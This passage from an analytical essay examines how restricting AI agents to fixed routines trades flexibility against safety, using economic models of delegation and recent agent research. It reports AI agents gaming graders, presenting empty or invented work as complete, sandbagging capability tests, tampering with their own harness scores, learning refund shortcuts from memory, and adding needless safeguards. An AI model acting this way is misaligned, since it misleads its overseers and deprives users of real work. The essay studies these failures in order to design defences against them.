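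which depends only on the differences between the scores. The first routine therefore gets a probability of $1/(1 + e^{-4} + e^{-5})$, or about 98%, although it hardly fits the message at all. The designer can prevent this by adding a "none of these" option or by requiring a minimum score before any routine runs.

Some recent designs include such a fallback. *WorkflowGen* (2026) describes a system that reuses a stored sequence of steps if a request closely resembles an earlier one, rewrites the sequence if the resemblance is moderate, and otherwise starts from scratch. In *Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store* (2026), the agent either matches a request to a vetted workflow or passes it to a team of software-engineering agents, which builds a new one. If the agent improvises in the meantime, the current request is no better protected than it would be with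 an ordinary open-ended agent.

Both designs work only if the agent recognises that a request is new. "Cancel my order" and "cancel my order if it hasn't shipped" are worded so similarly that a system could easily run the first routine for both. Researchers seem to have tested this failure much less than failures caused by outdated assumptions, so it is hard to say how often it would happen.

Companies also fall back on the nearest routine. In a 2005 study of newspapers facing the rise of digital media, Clark Gilbert distinguished a failure to invest from a failure to change routines. A strong sense of threat led newspapers to put money into their websites, but it also made their routines more rigid, and they tended to treat the website as another edition of the printed paper. These are case studies, so they don't show how common the pattern is. They do suggest that spending more on an agent,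 for example by switching to a better model, won't help much if its repertoire still has no routine for the new situation.

### How routines can help with the unexpected

Sticking to one routine can work better even when conditions vary. In Egidi and Narduzzo's experiment, the ten pairs that used a single strategy did better overall than the pairs that used both. Bonini and Egidi suggest this is because a partner's moves are then easier to interpret. If the colour player takes the face-up card, a partner who knows both strategies may not be able to tell which one the colour player is using. Attanasi and colleagues found that routine also helped people playing alone, provided they hadn't fully learned the first strategy. Among people who had learned it, those who switched needed fewer moves but took longer.

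Routines also free attention. Nelson and Winter note in *Skills* that skilled performers concentrate on what they are trying to achieve at each moment, not on the details. A pilot who doesn't have to think about the order of the checklist has more attention for the snow on the wing. Flight 90's first officer did comment on the engine readings during takeoff, but the captain continued.

Gersick and Hackman list five things that may prompt a group to change its routines: a new situation, a failure, a milestone in the group's work, an intervention that draws attention to its norms, and a change in its structure. A new situation or a failure can prompt a change only if somebody notices it, which is unlikely when a system reports every task as done.

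A fixed software routine can include a check that runs every time. Xu and colleagues gave some agents a handwritten record of an earlier task, which ended with a step that read back the result. The agents copied this check along with the outdated request and succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 46% when they had done the earlier task themselves. But a check only helps if the agent then corrects the mistake. When the service returned the stored result after every change, success rose from 45% to 79%. In 59 of the 77 remaining failures, the agent received a result that showed the mistake and didn't try again.

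### Telling an outdated routine from gaming

An outdated routine and a gamed task can both end with an agent presenting unfinished work as complete. One of Thaman's agents submitted an empty file in place of a trained model, and the calendar agent stored a meeting without participants. The first agent was trying to pass a check, but the calendar agent gained nothing by using the old field name, "attendees". Correcting the score is a sensible response to gaming, but it would not stop a fixed script from using the old name.

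Specification gaming tends to raise an agent's score, so unusually high scores are a reason to investigate. The score is a less useful warning of an outdated routine, which may raise it, lower it or leave it unchanged. But an outdated routine is easier to deal with in other ways. It makes the same mistake whenever the same conditions occur, so anyone who finds one case can search for the rest. It also won't adapt to evade a new check, as an agent optimizing its score might.

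How soon anyone notices a failure depends largely on the systems around the agent. *SHIELDA* (2025) notes that scripts for office work can fail when a button moves or a form field is renamed. If the script stops, somebody finds out quickly, but the calendar accepted the old field name, so nothing stopped. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) points out that silent failures are also harder to repair because there may be no error log. Xu and colleagues suggest making services reject unknown fields, which would make some silent failures visible, but they have not tested this.

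Schabert and Peters come closest to measuring whether restriction replaces one kind of failure with another. They tested four models on the same company procedures, given either all at once in the prompt or one enforced step at a time. They also counted shortcut answers, meaning correct answers from runs that used fewer than half the expected tools. The table shows how enforcing the steps changed the results, in percentage points of all runs.

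| Model | Shortcut answers | Correct answers that followed the procedure | All correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | −4.2 | +6.5 | +2.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −2.9 | +0.4 | −2.5 |
| GLM 5 | −1.9 | −2.9 | −4.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −2.1 | −1.7 | −3.8 |

For the three larger models, enforcement nearly eliminated shortcuts but also reduced total correct answers. DeepSeek lost only answers it had reached by shortcuts. GLM also lost some it had reached properly, and Kimi may have too, though that loss could be due to chance. The small model, Ministral, followed the procedure much more often, though its overall gain could also be due to chance. Averaged over the models, the largest losses were in tasks with branching decisions, where an agent that sees only the current step can't look ahead. Correct answers that followed the procedure fell by 21.6 points in video classification and by 14.0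 in one task on detecting referral abuse.

The comparison counted agents as compliant if they used half the expected tools, which is a lenient standard. When Schabert and Peters required all of them, GLM and Kimi complied slightly less often with enforcement than without it. The main results also cover procedures that still worked, so they leave out most of the harm that outdated assumptions could do. In the warehouse task, where the procedure didn't work, enforcement made the answers worse, but its step-by-step records showed that the barcode checker was faulty. The freer agents had got the right answers without the checker, which hid the fault.

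## How much flexibility to give up

Removing a routine from an agent's repertoire prevents the agent from misusing it, but also from using it well. Economists and control theorists studied this trade-off long before language-model agents existed. Their models are very simple, but they give usable rules for which routines to allow and how much choice to leave the agent.

### When to leave a routine out

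In *The Origin of Predictable Behavior* (1983), the economist Ronald Heiner argued that people who can't reliably tell when an action is appropriate may do better without the option of taking it, even though they could ignore that option when they don't need it.

The economist Richard Langlois gives the condition in a compact form in *Coherence and Flexibility* (1986). Let $\pi$ be the probability that a case is the right time for a routine, $r$ the probability that the agent uses the routine when the time is right, and $w$ the probability that it uses the routine when the time is wrong. Let $g$ be the gain from using it at the right time and $l$ the loss from using it at the wrong time. The routine belongs in the repertoire if $\pi r g - (1-\pi) w l > 0$, or equivalently

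$$\frac{r}{w} \;>\; \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{l}{g}.$$

The left side measures the agent's reliability, and the right side is the least reliability that makes the routine worth having.

Suppose a customer-service agent has a routine that refunds an order without asking for the goods back. This is the right response to 10% of complaints, so $\pi = 0.1$, and there are nine complaints where it is wrong for every one where it is right. A correct refund gains the company $10 and a mistaken one costs it $50, five times as much, so the right-hand side is $9 \times 5 = 45$. Suppose also that the agent gives 90% of the refunds it should. If it wrongly gives refunds in only 5% of the other cases, its ratio is $0.9/0.05 = 18$, which is below 45, and the company should remove the routine. At 1%, the ratio is 90, and the company should keep it.

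Routines for rare situations have to meet a much higher standard. If the refund were correct for only 1% of complaints, the right side would be 495, and the routine would be worth allowing only if the agent misused it in fewer than 0.2% of the cases where a refund was wrong. Heiner concludes that a sensible repertoire leaves out some actions that would help in rare conditions.

Heiner had honest mistakes in mind, but optimizing a flawed proxy can raise $w$ far more than poor judgement does. Suppose the agent's score is the share of complaints that customers mark as resolved. Refunds please nearly everyone, so an agent that maximizes this score gives one every time. Both $r$ and $w$ are then 1, and the company loses $44 per complaint on average, even if the agent can tell which complaints deserve a refund. The designer therefore has to measure $w$ while the agent is optimizing the score it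 will have in use, because testing whether it recognises the right cases is not enough.

The same routine may also suit one model and not another. If $w$ equalled the cheating rates in Gray Swan's tests, the refund routine would pass with GPT-6.2 Astra (0.8%) and fail with Claude Fable 5.2 (4.1%). Rates from tests with exploits left open are poor estimates of $w$ in ordinary work, but they show that a repertoire may need revision when the model changes.

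Heiner's condition is only a first screen because it applies to each routine separately. An agent that can't give refunds may send expensive replacements instead. Two routines that each meet the condition can also do harm when combined, as the file assistant's commands for finding and moving files can.

### Stable and erratic work

Heiner also concluded more broadly that greater uncertainty leads to smaller repertoires and more predictable behaviour. In a 1991 working paper, Langlois and Thomas Miceli show that this requires a further assumption. Their agent faces two situations, each with its own right action, and earns nothing for the wrong one. It can always take the same action and succeed as often as the matching situation occurs, or judge each case and succeed as often as its judgement is right. An agent that judges correctly 80% of the time should therefore stick to one action if the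 matching situation occurs 95% of the time, but judge case by case if it occurs only 60% of the time.

If reliability stays constant, then, more varied work calls for more flexibility. Heiner's conclusion holds only if variety also makes the agent worse at telling situations apart. In the pattern Langlois and Miceli find most plausible, both effects operate, so behaviour is fixed when uncertainty is low, becomes flexible as uncertainty grows, and becomes fixed again once the agent can no longer tell situations apart.

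On this account, restricting an agent reduces its performance least in very uniform work, such as processing standard invoices, and in work so confusing that the agent's judgement is nearly useless. It reduces performance most between these extremes, where cases vary a good deal but the agent can usually tell them apart, as is probably true of much office work.

### Matching the variety of cases

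A repertoire can also be too small for the work, however well the agent chooses from it. W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, formulated this as the law of requisite variety. An agent can keep outcomes steady only if its responses are as varied as the disturbances it faces. The law assumes that no single response produces the same outcome for two different disturbances. With nine disturbances and three responses, there must then be at least $9/3 = 3$ different outcomes, so the agent can't always secure the one it is supposed to.

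Langlois illustrates the law with a game in which the environment makes one of three moves and the agent scores 3 points for matching it and nothing otherwise. An agent with all three responses can always score. If the designer removes one response, the agent scores nothing whenever the environment makes the matching move, however well it chooses between the other two.

If a help desk receives 200 kinds of request, each needing its own routine, an agent with 40 routines has no proper response to 160 of them. But if its routines cover the 40 most common kinds, and these make up 95% of requests, it lacks a routine for only one request in twenty.

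The law is also weaker when one response works for many disturbances. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an online article about Ashby's principle, gives the example of a bacterium that has only two actions, making random movements more often or making them less often, yet it finds food and avoids poisons in quite a complicated environment.

Langlois adds such a response to the game, a fourth action that scores 2 points whatever the environment does. An agent that identifies the environment's move more than two-thirds of the time does better by trying to match it, but a less reliable agent should take the fourth action every time. Langlois calls the fourth action's advantage state flexibility (one action works in many situations), as opposed to action flexibility (having many actions to choose from).

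An agent can use a command line in nearly every situation, but only because it can do nearly anything with one, including gaming its task. Designers can add state flexibility more safely with routines that do the same harmless thing in every situation, such as saving the work and stopping, undoing the last change, or asking a person.

### The case for escalation

Langlois and Miceli suggest that the general action can also represent paying to find out what the situation is, which is close to what an escalation routine does. Suppose that handling a case correctly is worth $P$, a mistake costs $D$, and asking a person costs $c$. An agent that would be right with probability $r$ should ask if

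$$(1-r)(P+D) > c.$$

With $P = \$10$, $D = \$50$ and $c = \$5$, the agent should ask whenever it is less than about 92% sure. If a mistake cost nothing beyond the lost $10, the agent should ask only when it is less than 50% sure. These figures assume the person always handles the case correctly. If people mishandle 5% of the cases they receive, the 92% threshold falls to about 87%.

Escalation also meets Heiner's condition easily because unnecessary requests for help do little harm. Suppose that 10% of cases need a person, that asking in those cases saves $50, and that asking unnecessarily wastes $5. The right side of the condition is then $9 \times 0.1 = 0.9$. An agent that asked for help at random would have a ratio of 1 and still meet it. Nearly every repertoire should therefore include an escalation routine, even if the agent is bad at detecting when it needs help.

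The main drawback is that people have to handle the cases the repertoire doesn't cover. If a help desk receives 10,000 requests a day and escalates 5% of them, and each escalated request takes a person five minutes, the staff have about 42 hours of extra work every day. If there are too few staff, they will probably start approving cases without reading them, and escalation will no longer protect anyone.

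The proxy can also discourage an agent from escalating. Suppose an accepted answer scores 1, a rejected one scores 0 and a request for help scores 0.9. An agent that maximizes its expected score asks for help when it is less than 90% confident that its answer will be accepted. In the data-entry job, the loose checker accepts invented summaries, so the agent expects its answer to pass and never reports the empty file. Rewarding escalation therefore helps when the agent is unsure its answer will be accepted, but it does not prevent gaming when the agent expects the checker to accept a wrong answer. Raising the reward to 1 would not solve this, because the agent could then escalate everything.

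When ordinary code can detect the condition, such as an empty file, designers can avoid the problem by having that code trigger the escalation. Otherwise, they have to rely on the model, which may do better than this calculation suggests. GPT-5, for example, often used the stop-and-flag option even though this gave up any chance of passing.

### Limits on how far an agent may go

Many decisions are matters of degree, such as how much money to spend or how long to search. In the 1970s the economist Bengt Holmström began to study how much freedom an employer should give an employee who knows more about a decision but wants something slightly different. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) explains that if the employer can't correct this difference through pay, the employer's problem is to choose a set of permitted decisions and let the employee pick from it. When the two parties'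 preferences are close enough, the best set is a single range.

Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, give a short proof for the standard example, which draws on work by Holmström and by Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano. The right action $\theta$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the agent can see it. The principal, who sets the rules, loses $(a-\theta)^2$ when the agent takes action $a$. The agent would like to take $\theta + b$, where $b$ is its bias. If $b$ is at most 1/2, the best rule is to let the agent take any action up to $1-b$, and the principal's average loss is

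$$b^2 - \tfrac{4}{3}b^3.$$

With a larger bias, the principal should ignore the agent and always take the action 1/2, for an average loss of 1/12.

For example, suppose an agent buys computing time for jobs that need between $0 and $1,000, and always wants to spend $250 more than the job needs. Then $b = 0.25$, and the best cap is $750. The cap has no effect on jobs that need less than $500. On a job that needs $600, it reduces the excess from $250 to $150. On a job that needs $1,000, it leaves the agent $250 short instead of $250 over, which is equally bad in this model. So no job turns out worse than it would without the cap.

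The table gives the average loss for several amounts of bias. In the last column, the agent only advises and a person decides.

| Bias $b$ | Full freedom | Cap at $1-b$ | One fixed action | Agent advises, person decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 | 0.0833 | 0.0159 |
| 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 | 0.0833 | 0.0308 |
| 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0417 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |
| 0.40 | 0.1600 | 0.0747 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |

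A single fixed action performs very poorly when the agent is only slightly biased. Full freedom is better than a fixed action until $b$ reaches about 0.29, and the cap is better than either until $b$ reaches 0.5. In this model, the best response to moderate bias is to rule out extreme actions and allow the ordinary range.

Letting a person decide, as in the last column, is less safe than it seems because a person who knows that the agent exaggerates will discount its reports. This gives the agent reason to exaggerate more, until only vague messages are credible. Once $b$ reaches 0.25, the agent can't credibly convey anything. These figures assume that the agent shades its reports strategically and that nobody can check them, but they are still a good reason for an escalation routine to pass on the original case along with the agent's account.

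### Caps for AI agents

Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, apply the same model to AI agents, with the cap as a limit on spending, tool use or authorization. They also allow the designer to be unsure of the agent's bias. If it has mean $\bar b$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the best cap is

$$1 - \sqrt{\bar b^2 + \sigma^2},$$

as long as no possible bias exceeds the cap. If the bias is certainly 0.25, the cap is 0.75 and the average loss is 0.042. If it is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.45, the mean is the same, but the cap falls to 0.68 and the average loss rises to 0.050. A poorly understood agent therefore warrants tighter limits than a well-understood one with the same average bias.

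Developers often test an agent before deciding what it may do. In Bergemann and colleagues' model, an agent can understate its ability but can't overstate it. If stronger agents are less biased, tests work well, because the designer can give them looser caps and they have no reason to hide their ability. If stronger agents are more biased, the designer would like to give them tighter caps, but they could avoid these by deliberately doing badly on the test, so testing is no better for the designer than a single cap for everyone.

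These results fit some kinds of gaming better than others. *Random Cap* (2026), which looks for limits that guarantee a good result even in the worst case, notes that its results depend on constant bias and quadratic loss. If the bias varies with the situation, the designer may also need lower limits or a more complicated set of permitted actions. An agent that always overspends has a roughly constant bias, but one that invents a summary only when the file is empty has a bias that varies, and no limit on quantity would stop it.

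*Simple Delegated Choice* (2024) studies a setting closer to a repertoire of routines. The agent chooses from a finite list of options and overvalues each by a known amount. One simple rule removes every option that the agent overvalues by more than some threshold. If the options' values are independent, a well-chosen threshold achieves at least a third of the value that the best possible rule would. A threshold that is too high admits options that attract the agent but are worth little, and one that is too low leaves the agent too few options.

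A designer could apply this rule by comparing each routine's average score with reviewers' judgement of the results, then removing the most overrated routines. At the help desk, the designer would remove "close the ticket" long before "investigate". But the guarantee fails when the options' values are related, as they often are for routines used in the same job.

A shared limit on several decisions may also work better than a separate limit on each. In *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022), an agent makes two decisions with the same bias in each. When the bias is large, separate limits would leave the agent no freedom, but a shared budget leaves it some. For example, an agent that wants to overspend equally on computing and data has no reason to favour one over the other, so the designer can fix the total and let the agent use its knowledge to divide the money.

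Designers can also limit the share of cases an agent can affect. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, consider a designer who knows that 25% of patients need a treatment but doesn't know whether an AI adviser is helpful or malicious. If the designer tells the AI only whether a patient belongs to a certain 1% of the population, the AI can cause at most 1% of the population to receive the wrong treatment. A larger share raises both the possible benefit and the possible harm. A company could similarly let an agent improvise on one request in a hundred while fixed routines handle the rest.

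Users may try to get around a limit, too. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) considers AI agents that act on what their users report. It proves that if a guardrail blocks the best action for a user who reports honestly, but leaves that action reachable through another report, honesty is not the user's best policy. For example, if a refund bot refuses refunds for late deliveries but grants them for damaged goods, customers with late deliveries have a reason to report damage. To remove that incentive, the company has to stop refunding damaged goods, refund late deliveries as well, or check the claims.

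### When some results can't be measured

In 1991 Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Strong rewards for the measured tasks draw effort away from the others. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores may neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Employers can weaken the rewards, which helps explain why many employees receive a fixed salary, or restrict what employees may do. Holmström and Milgrom found that the harder it is to measure someone's main work, the stronger the case for limiting their other activities.

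This is a direct economic argument for a fixed repertoire. If a help desk can count answered messages but can't easily assess the research behind each answer, an agent trained on the count will learn to skip the research. The designer has no good measure of research with which to correct the score, but can build a routine in which software looks up the customer's records before the agent may write anything. The agent may still ignore the records, as the research agents that guessed their answers ignored their search results, but it can't save time by skipping the lookup.

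Holmström and Milgrom also recommend giving easily measured tasks to one employee and hard-to-measure tasks to another, so that rewards for the first kind don't draw effort away from the second. For AI systems, this suggests training one model against a score for work that can be scored reliably, such as data extraction, and using a model without that training for work such as judging complaints. The analogy is imperfect because employees tire and dislike risk, both of which matter in the original model, but the argument about neglected tasks requires only an agent that responds to the score.

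### What restriction has cost in practice

The best-known test of fixed workflows on software tasks is Agentless, a system that Chunqiu Steven Xia and colleagues released in 2024. Most software repair systems at the time let a language model decide which files to open and which commands to run. Agentless used a fixed procedure instead. The model located the fault, first by file and then by line, and wrote several possible repairs. Ordinary software then tested them and chose one. Agentless fixed 32% of the 300 bugs in SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench, which was more than any open-source agent had fixed. The average cost was $0.70 per bug.

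Later that year, Agentless fixed 50.8% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a larger, human-checked set, using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the same model, Anthropic's own simple agent fixed 49%, and an open-source agent called OpenHands fixed 53%. For that model and that kind of task, the fixed procedure did about as well as the agents. By the end of 2025, simple agents with a command line and newer models were fixing more than 70%. Most of that increase probably came from better models, many of them trained to work as open-ended agents, so it doesn't show how well a fixed procedure would have done with the same models.

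Bug repair also suits a fixed procedure because every task has the same structure. Schabert and Peters tested more varied company procedures, and enforcing the steps lowered the share of correct answers by less than five percentage points for each of the three larger models.

Defences against prompt injection offer another measure of how much flexibility restrictions take away. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is similar to the plan-then-execute design but stricter. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it, one language model writes a plan from the user's request alone, and a second model, which has no tools, reads any untrusted data. Software then carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a set of rules before each tool call. For example, if a hidden instruction in a document changes the address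 for an email, the software can refuse to send the email.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of office tasks with planted attacks. They reported that it completed 77% of tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended system. This seven-point loss is larger than the ones Schabert and Peters found, but CaMeL provided a guarantee that their enforced steps did not.

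*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the design to groups of agents and identifies another drawback. An ordinary agent can call a tool and work out the format from the result. CaMeL's planner has to write code to read the result without having seen it, so somebody must document the format in advance. The researchers found that their systems needed this documentation to perform reasonably well. They regard it as a modest, one-time job for each set of tools. That may be optimistic for a company whose tools change often, given how badly agents with outdated experience did in the tests by Xu and colleagues.

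Whether this loss is worthwhile depends on how often the agent would game its task and how much harm that would do. Suppose a completed task is worth $1 and a gamed one costs the company $H$. A drop of seven percentage points in the completion rate then costs seven cents per attempted task. If confinement prevented all gaming, it would be worthwhile whenever the gaming rate times $H$ exceeded $0.07. At GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8% in Gray Swan's tests, $H$ would have to be more than $8.75. At Grok 4.7's rate of 50.9%, it would have to be more than about 14 cents. Real repertoires won't prevent all gaming, and agents probably game ordinary tasks less often than they do in such tests, so the thresholds would be higher in practice. But the calculation suggests that confining the best current models makes sense mainly where a single gamed task could be very expensive.

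### Autonomy, cost and audit

Companies have strong commercial reasons to prefer open-ended agents. A developer can sell the same agent for thousands of jobs, whereas someone has to build and maintain a repertoire for each job. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) gives this preference some support. Trusting an agent with every decision requires near-perfect alignment, but a misaligned agent may still be worth more than a perfectly aligned one that can handle fewer problems. For example, suppose each agent receives one request of every kind it can handle. An aligned agent that handles 40 kinds at an average value of $1 is worth $40, while a misaligned agent that handles 200 kinds at an average value of 30 cents is worth $60.

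That comparison requires an accurate estimate of the average value, and gaming makes it hard to get one. A company sees immediately when a confined agent declines a request. It may not find out for months that an open-ended agent invented a summary, which may already have harmed a customer or another department. Companies will therefore probably give agents more freedom than the full benefits and harms would justify.

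Fixed routines also have commercial advantages. A workflow with five calls to a language model costs about the same every time, while an open-ended agent may make eight calls on one task and eighty on the next. In its 2024 guide for developers, Anthropic warned that autonomous agents cost more and can compound their errors, and recommended workflows for well-defined tasks that need predictability.

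A fixed repertoire is also easier to audit. Auditors can read and test 40 routines before anyone uses them, and a log of which routines ran, with which inputs, is much shorter than a transcript of everything an open-ended agent tried. A bank or hospital may have to explain a decision years later, so easier auditing could matter more to it than a slightly higher task completion rate.

These advantages are greatest for common tasks. If a routine costs $4,000 to write and test, and saves 50 cents per run compared with an open-ended agent, it pays for itself after 8,000 runs. A company that processes 100,000 standard refunds a year would recover the cost in about a month, but for a request that arrives 20 times a year it would take 400 years. A specialized routine is also least likely to meet Heiner's condition when requests are rare. Rare requests are better sent to a person if a mistake would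 be serious, and to an open-ended agent if somebody can easily check and undo the result.

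## What happens when the routines themselves are revised

Any repertoire eventually needs revision, because forms change, tools break and new kinds of request arrive. If whoever revises it admits the routines that score best, the revision process becomes a search for high scores, even if the agent never searches.

### The revision loop

Routines are usually revised in a loop. A person or a model proposes new routines, tests them on some cases, scores the results, keeps the best and starts again, often by modifying the ones kept. Suppose a help desk allows its agent ten routines. Each week a language model proposes 20 more, and the software keeps the ten that score highest out of the 30. The agent never has more than ten routines, but after a year the software has selected them from 1,050.

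The risk of gaming depends on the number of routines tried, which reaches 1,050 after a year of the loop. In the earlier model, one routine in 1,000 contains a loophole that outscores every honest routine. Ten routines that nobody selected by score have about a 1% chance of including one. After a year of the loop, the chance is $1 - 0.999^{1050}$, or 65%, and once a routine with a loophole is on the menu, no honest routine can outscore it and take its place. The $n$-times bound on harm also loosens. An agent that always picks the top scorer on this menu may do up to 1,050 times the average harm of all the routines tried, rather than ten times.

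The problem may be worse than the figure of 1,050 implies, because later proposals build on earlier winners. If a routine that closes tickets slightly too early scores well, next week's proposals will probably include some that close them even earlier. Revising routines more slowly is much safer, since an engineer who tests five candidates twice a year would take a century to try 1,000.

### How firms search and markets select

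Nelson and Winter describe two ways an industry's routines change. The first is search, in which a firm whose profits fall below an acceptable level looks for a better routine, usually by modifying what it already does or copying a competitor. Firms with satisfactory profits carry on as before. The second is market selection, in which firms with profitable routines grow and the rest shrink, so a routine can spread through an industry without any firm changing how it works.

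Firms that search for new routines only when they are dissatisfied try far fewer than a loop that runs every week. A designer could do the same by revising a routine only after it fails. Market selection is more worrying because it can spread a routine that games a measure even if nobody intends to game it.

Scientific laboratories are a documented case. *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) models laboratories that differ in how carefully they work. Careless laboratories publish more, and so train more of the researchers who found new ones. In the model, care declines and false findings multiply, although no laboratory cheats or tries to lower its standards. The paper also collects 44 reviews of statistical power, the chance that a study detects a real effect. Power to detect small effects averaged only 24% and did not improve between 1960 and 2011, despite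 decades of warnings. These figures show that poor methods survived, but the explanation for their survival comes from the model.

Learning from results can also go wrong without any gaming. *Organizational Learning* (Barbara Levitt and James March, 1988) describes the competency trap, in which an organization gets good enough results from an inferior procedure that it never practises a better one long enough to see the benefit. Suppose the help desk's current routine handles 85% of cases correctly. A new one would reach 95% after a few adjustments but starts at 75%, so the loop discards it in the first week. Routines that exploit loopholes usually score well without practice, so this trap probably keeps out good routines more often than gaming ones.

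Levitt and March also describe superstitious learning, in which people draw confident lessons from results that their actions didn't cause. If a help desk adopts a new greeting the same week that engineers fix a billing fault, customer ratings will rise, and the help desk may credit the greeting and keep it for years.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Guardrails*, produced a similar result in language models. They showed five models records of a simple board game and asked which safeguards would remove the failures, although no failures had occurred. When the records had no notable pattern, no run added a safeguard against breaking an unnamed special rule. When a few games happened to repeat a square, 15 of 60 runs added that safeguard and cited violations that had never occurred. GLM-5.1 accounted for 11 of those 15 runs.

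In a loop that could add safeguards but not remove them, the needless safeguard was present in 1 of 60 runs after the first round and 11 of 60 after the fourth. It didn't raise any score, so this is not gaming. But a loop that never removes anything will collect such routines, which gives reviewers more to read. When the researchers accepted only safeguards that fixed a confirmed failure, the useful ones were still added and the needless one never was.

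### Agents that write their own routines

Voyager, which Guanzhi Wang and colleagues released in 2023, was an early language-model agent that built its own repertoire. It used GPT-4 to play the video game Minecraft. For each new task, it wrote a short program, ran it in the game and revised it to fix errors. Once a separate call to GPT-4 classified the task as complete, Voyager stored the program so that it could retrieve and build on it later. It collected 3.3 times as many different items as earlier agents.

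A survey by Ding, Zhou and colleagues, *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (2026), describes a shift in research from writing skills one at a time towards revising whole libraries automatically, using evaluations. In *SkillForge* (2026), for example, an agent's library grew from 44 skills to 90 during training on one set of tasks, while the system also revised unreliable skills. *Skill-V* (2026) notes that existing systems tend to add skills after failures and rarely re-examine the ones they already have. Its system treats each skill as a claim about when a method works, and later experience can refute that claim.

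*VeriHarness* (2026) uses a nearly minimal version of the revision loop to improve a library of skills for checking work. A model reads about failures on development tasks and the grader's comments, then proposes new libraries. The highest-scoring one replaces the current library if it does at least as well. Starting from an empty library, the loop raised scores on tasks not used in development by 11.0 points on one benchmark and 5.7 on another, and the learned skills did better than a library written by people. Selecting by results can therefore produce better routines, at least when the score is a good measure of quality.

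### Gaming in what agents learn

No published study seems to have searched a learned skill library for routines that game a score. The closest evidence comes from what agents store in memory and from changes they make to their own software.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, simulated a customer-service agent that saved its past cases and consulted them when handling new ones. Its behaviour was stable for the first 50 rounds. Then it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and by round 60 it had begun to treat refunds as the way to get high ratings. The agent had learned this routine from its own records, without anyone proposing or approving it. The lesson it drew was correct, because refunds do raise ratings.

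That example involved one simulated agent. In a larger test, the researchers gave seven leading models 40 handwritten case histories, each showing that a shortcut had worked well before. On average, the models acted against the interests of the user or the company in 71.8% of cases, compared with none when they had no histories. Telling them to treat past cases as references instead of rules reduced this to 51.4%. Because the researchers wrote the histories to make the shortcut tempting, these rates are weak evidence of how often models would learn a shortcut from ordinary experience.

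Shao and colleagues also found that selecting workflows by score can remove a good property that the score doesn't measure. They used a system called AFlow to revise a programming workflow over 20 rounds, selecting for correct code. The best workflow wrote three answers and picked one. The refusal rate for requests to write harmful code fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, apparently because the final step tended to pick more detailed answers, including more complete malicious programs.

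In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) studied systems that rewrite their own harness, meaning the software around a model, including its prompts, tools and control code. They searched the systems' records for tampering, such as an edit that replaces the recorded accuracy with a perfect score. A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, reviewed the changes made in each round and flagged suspected tampering. Among four self-improving systems, the share of rounds with at least one flag ranged from 18.3% for AFlow to 84.6% for ADAS.

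Much of what the auditor flagged may not be gaming. The definition covers broken rules about records, permissions and completeness, whether or not the change raised a score. The auditor also flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits that the researchers planted to test it. If it flagged ordinary edits as often, a round with ten of them would have a 48% chance of at least one false alarm. But the planted edits were meant to resemble tampering, so the rate for ordinary edits is probably lower.

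More importantly, selection didn't remove the flagged changes. In the two systems with the longest runs, the final best agents had an average of 3.5 and 5.2 of them, some from the first ten rounds of runs lasting 80 to 100. AFlow, which revises workflows, had only 0.3. The systems differ in many other ways, but this is a reason to let a loop revise only the routines, not the scoring program or the records.

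### Testing and reviewing new routines

A designer can test new routines on cases that played no part in selecting them. This catches routines that work only on the cases used to develop them. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, revised agents' harnesses using 45 command-line tasks, chose among the results with 10 more, and tested the winners on another 34. Across three models, the average success rate was 63.2% both before and after revision. They conclude that the revisions encoded shortcuts specific to the development tasks. But in a separate run that used the same tasks for revision and testing, success rose only from 67.6% to 69.7%, so there was little improvement that could have failed to carry over to new tasks.

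Held-out tests don't catch gaming when they use the same flawed score. A routine that gives everyone a refund will get high ratings from new customers too, and a loose checker will accept invented summaries of new files. Graders of the held-out cases therefore need a better measure than the loop uses, such as carefully checking each summary against its source. This is too slow for every candidate but may be practical for the few that reach the last stage.

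The held-out cases also become less informative as the loop reuses them. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a system that accepts a change only if it took effect and the improvement passes a statistical test. Across seven domains, the system gained 9 to 15.5 percentage points on sealed tests. A useless change passes such a statistical test by luck about 2.5% of the time, so a loop that tries 1,000 useless changes will admit about 25. The sealed tests remain informative only if their results don't influence what the loop keeps.

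A revision can also cause new failures without lowering the average score. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) found that revised harnesses succeed at some new tasks but fail at others that the original could do. A help desk should therefore check each new routine against cases the old one handled well, even if the overall score has risen.

Human review before admission can catch gaming that scores well on every test, because a reviewer can see, for example, that a routine closes tickets without investigating them. But the chance that reviewers miss a gaming routine grows as the loop produces more proposals. Suppose one proposal in 100 games the score and reviewers catch 90% of those. About one in 1,000 approved routines will then game the score, and after 1,000 approvals there is a 63% chance that at least one has got through. If the loop keeps the best scorers among the approved routines, it is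 likely to keep that one. Hiding the scores from reviewers would help, since a high score makes a strange routine look clever. If the proposing model receives the reasons for each rejection, it may also learn to write routines that reviewers find harder to fault.

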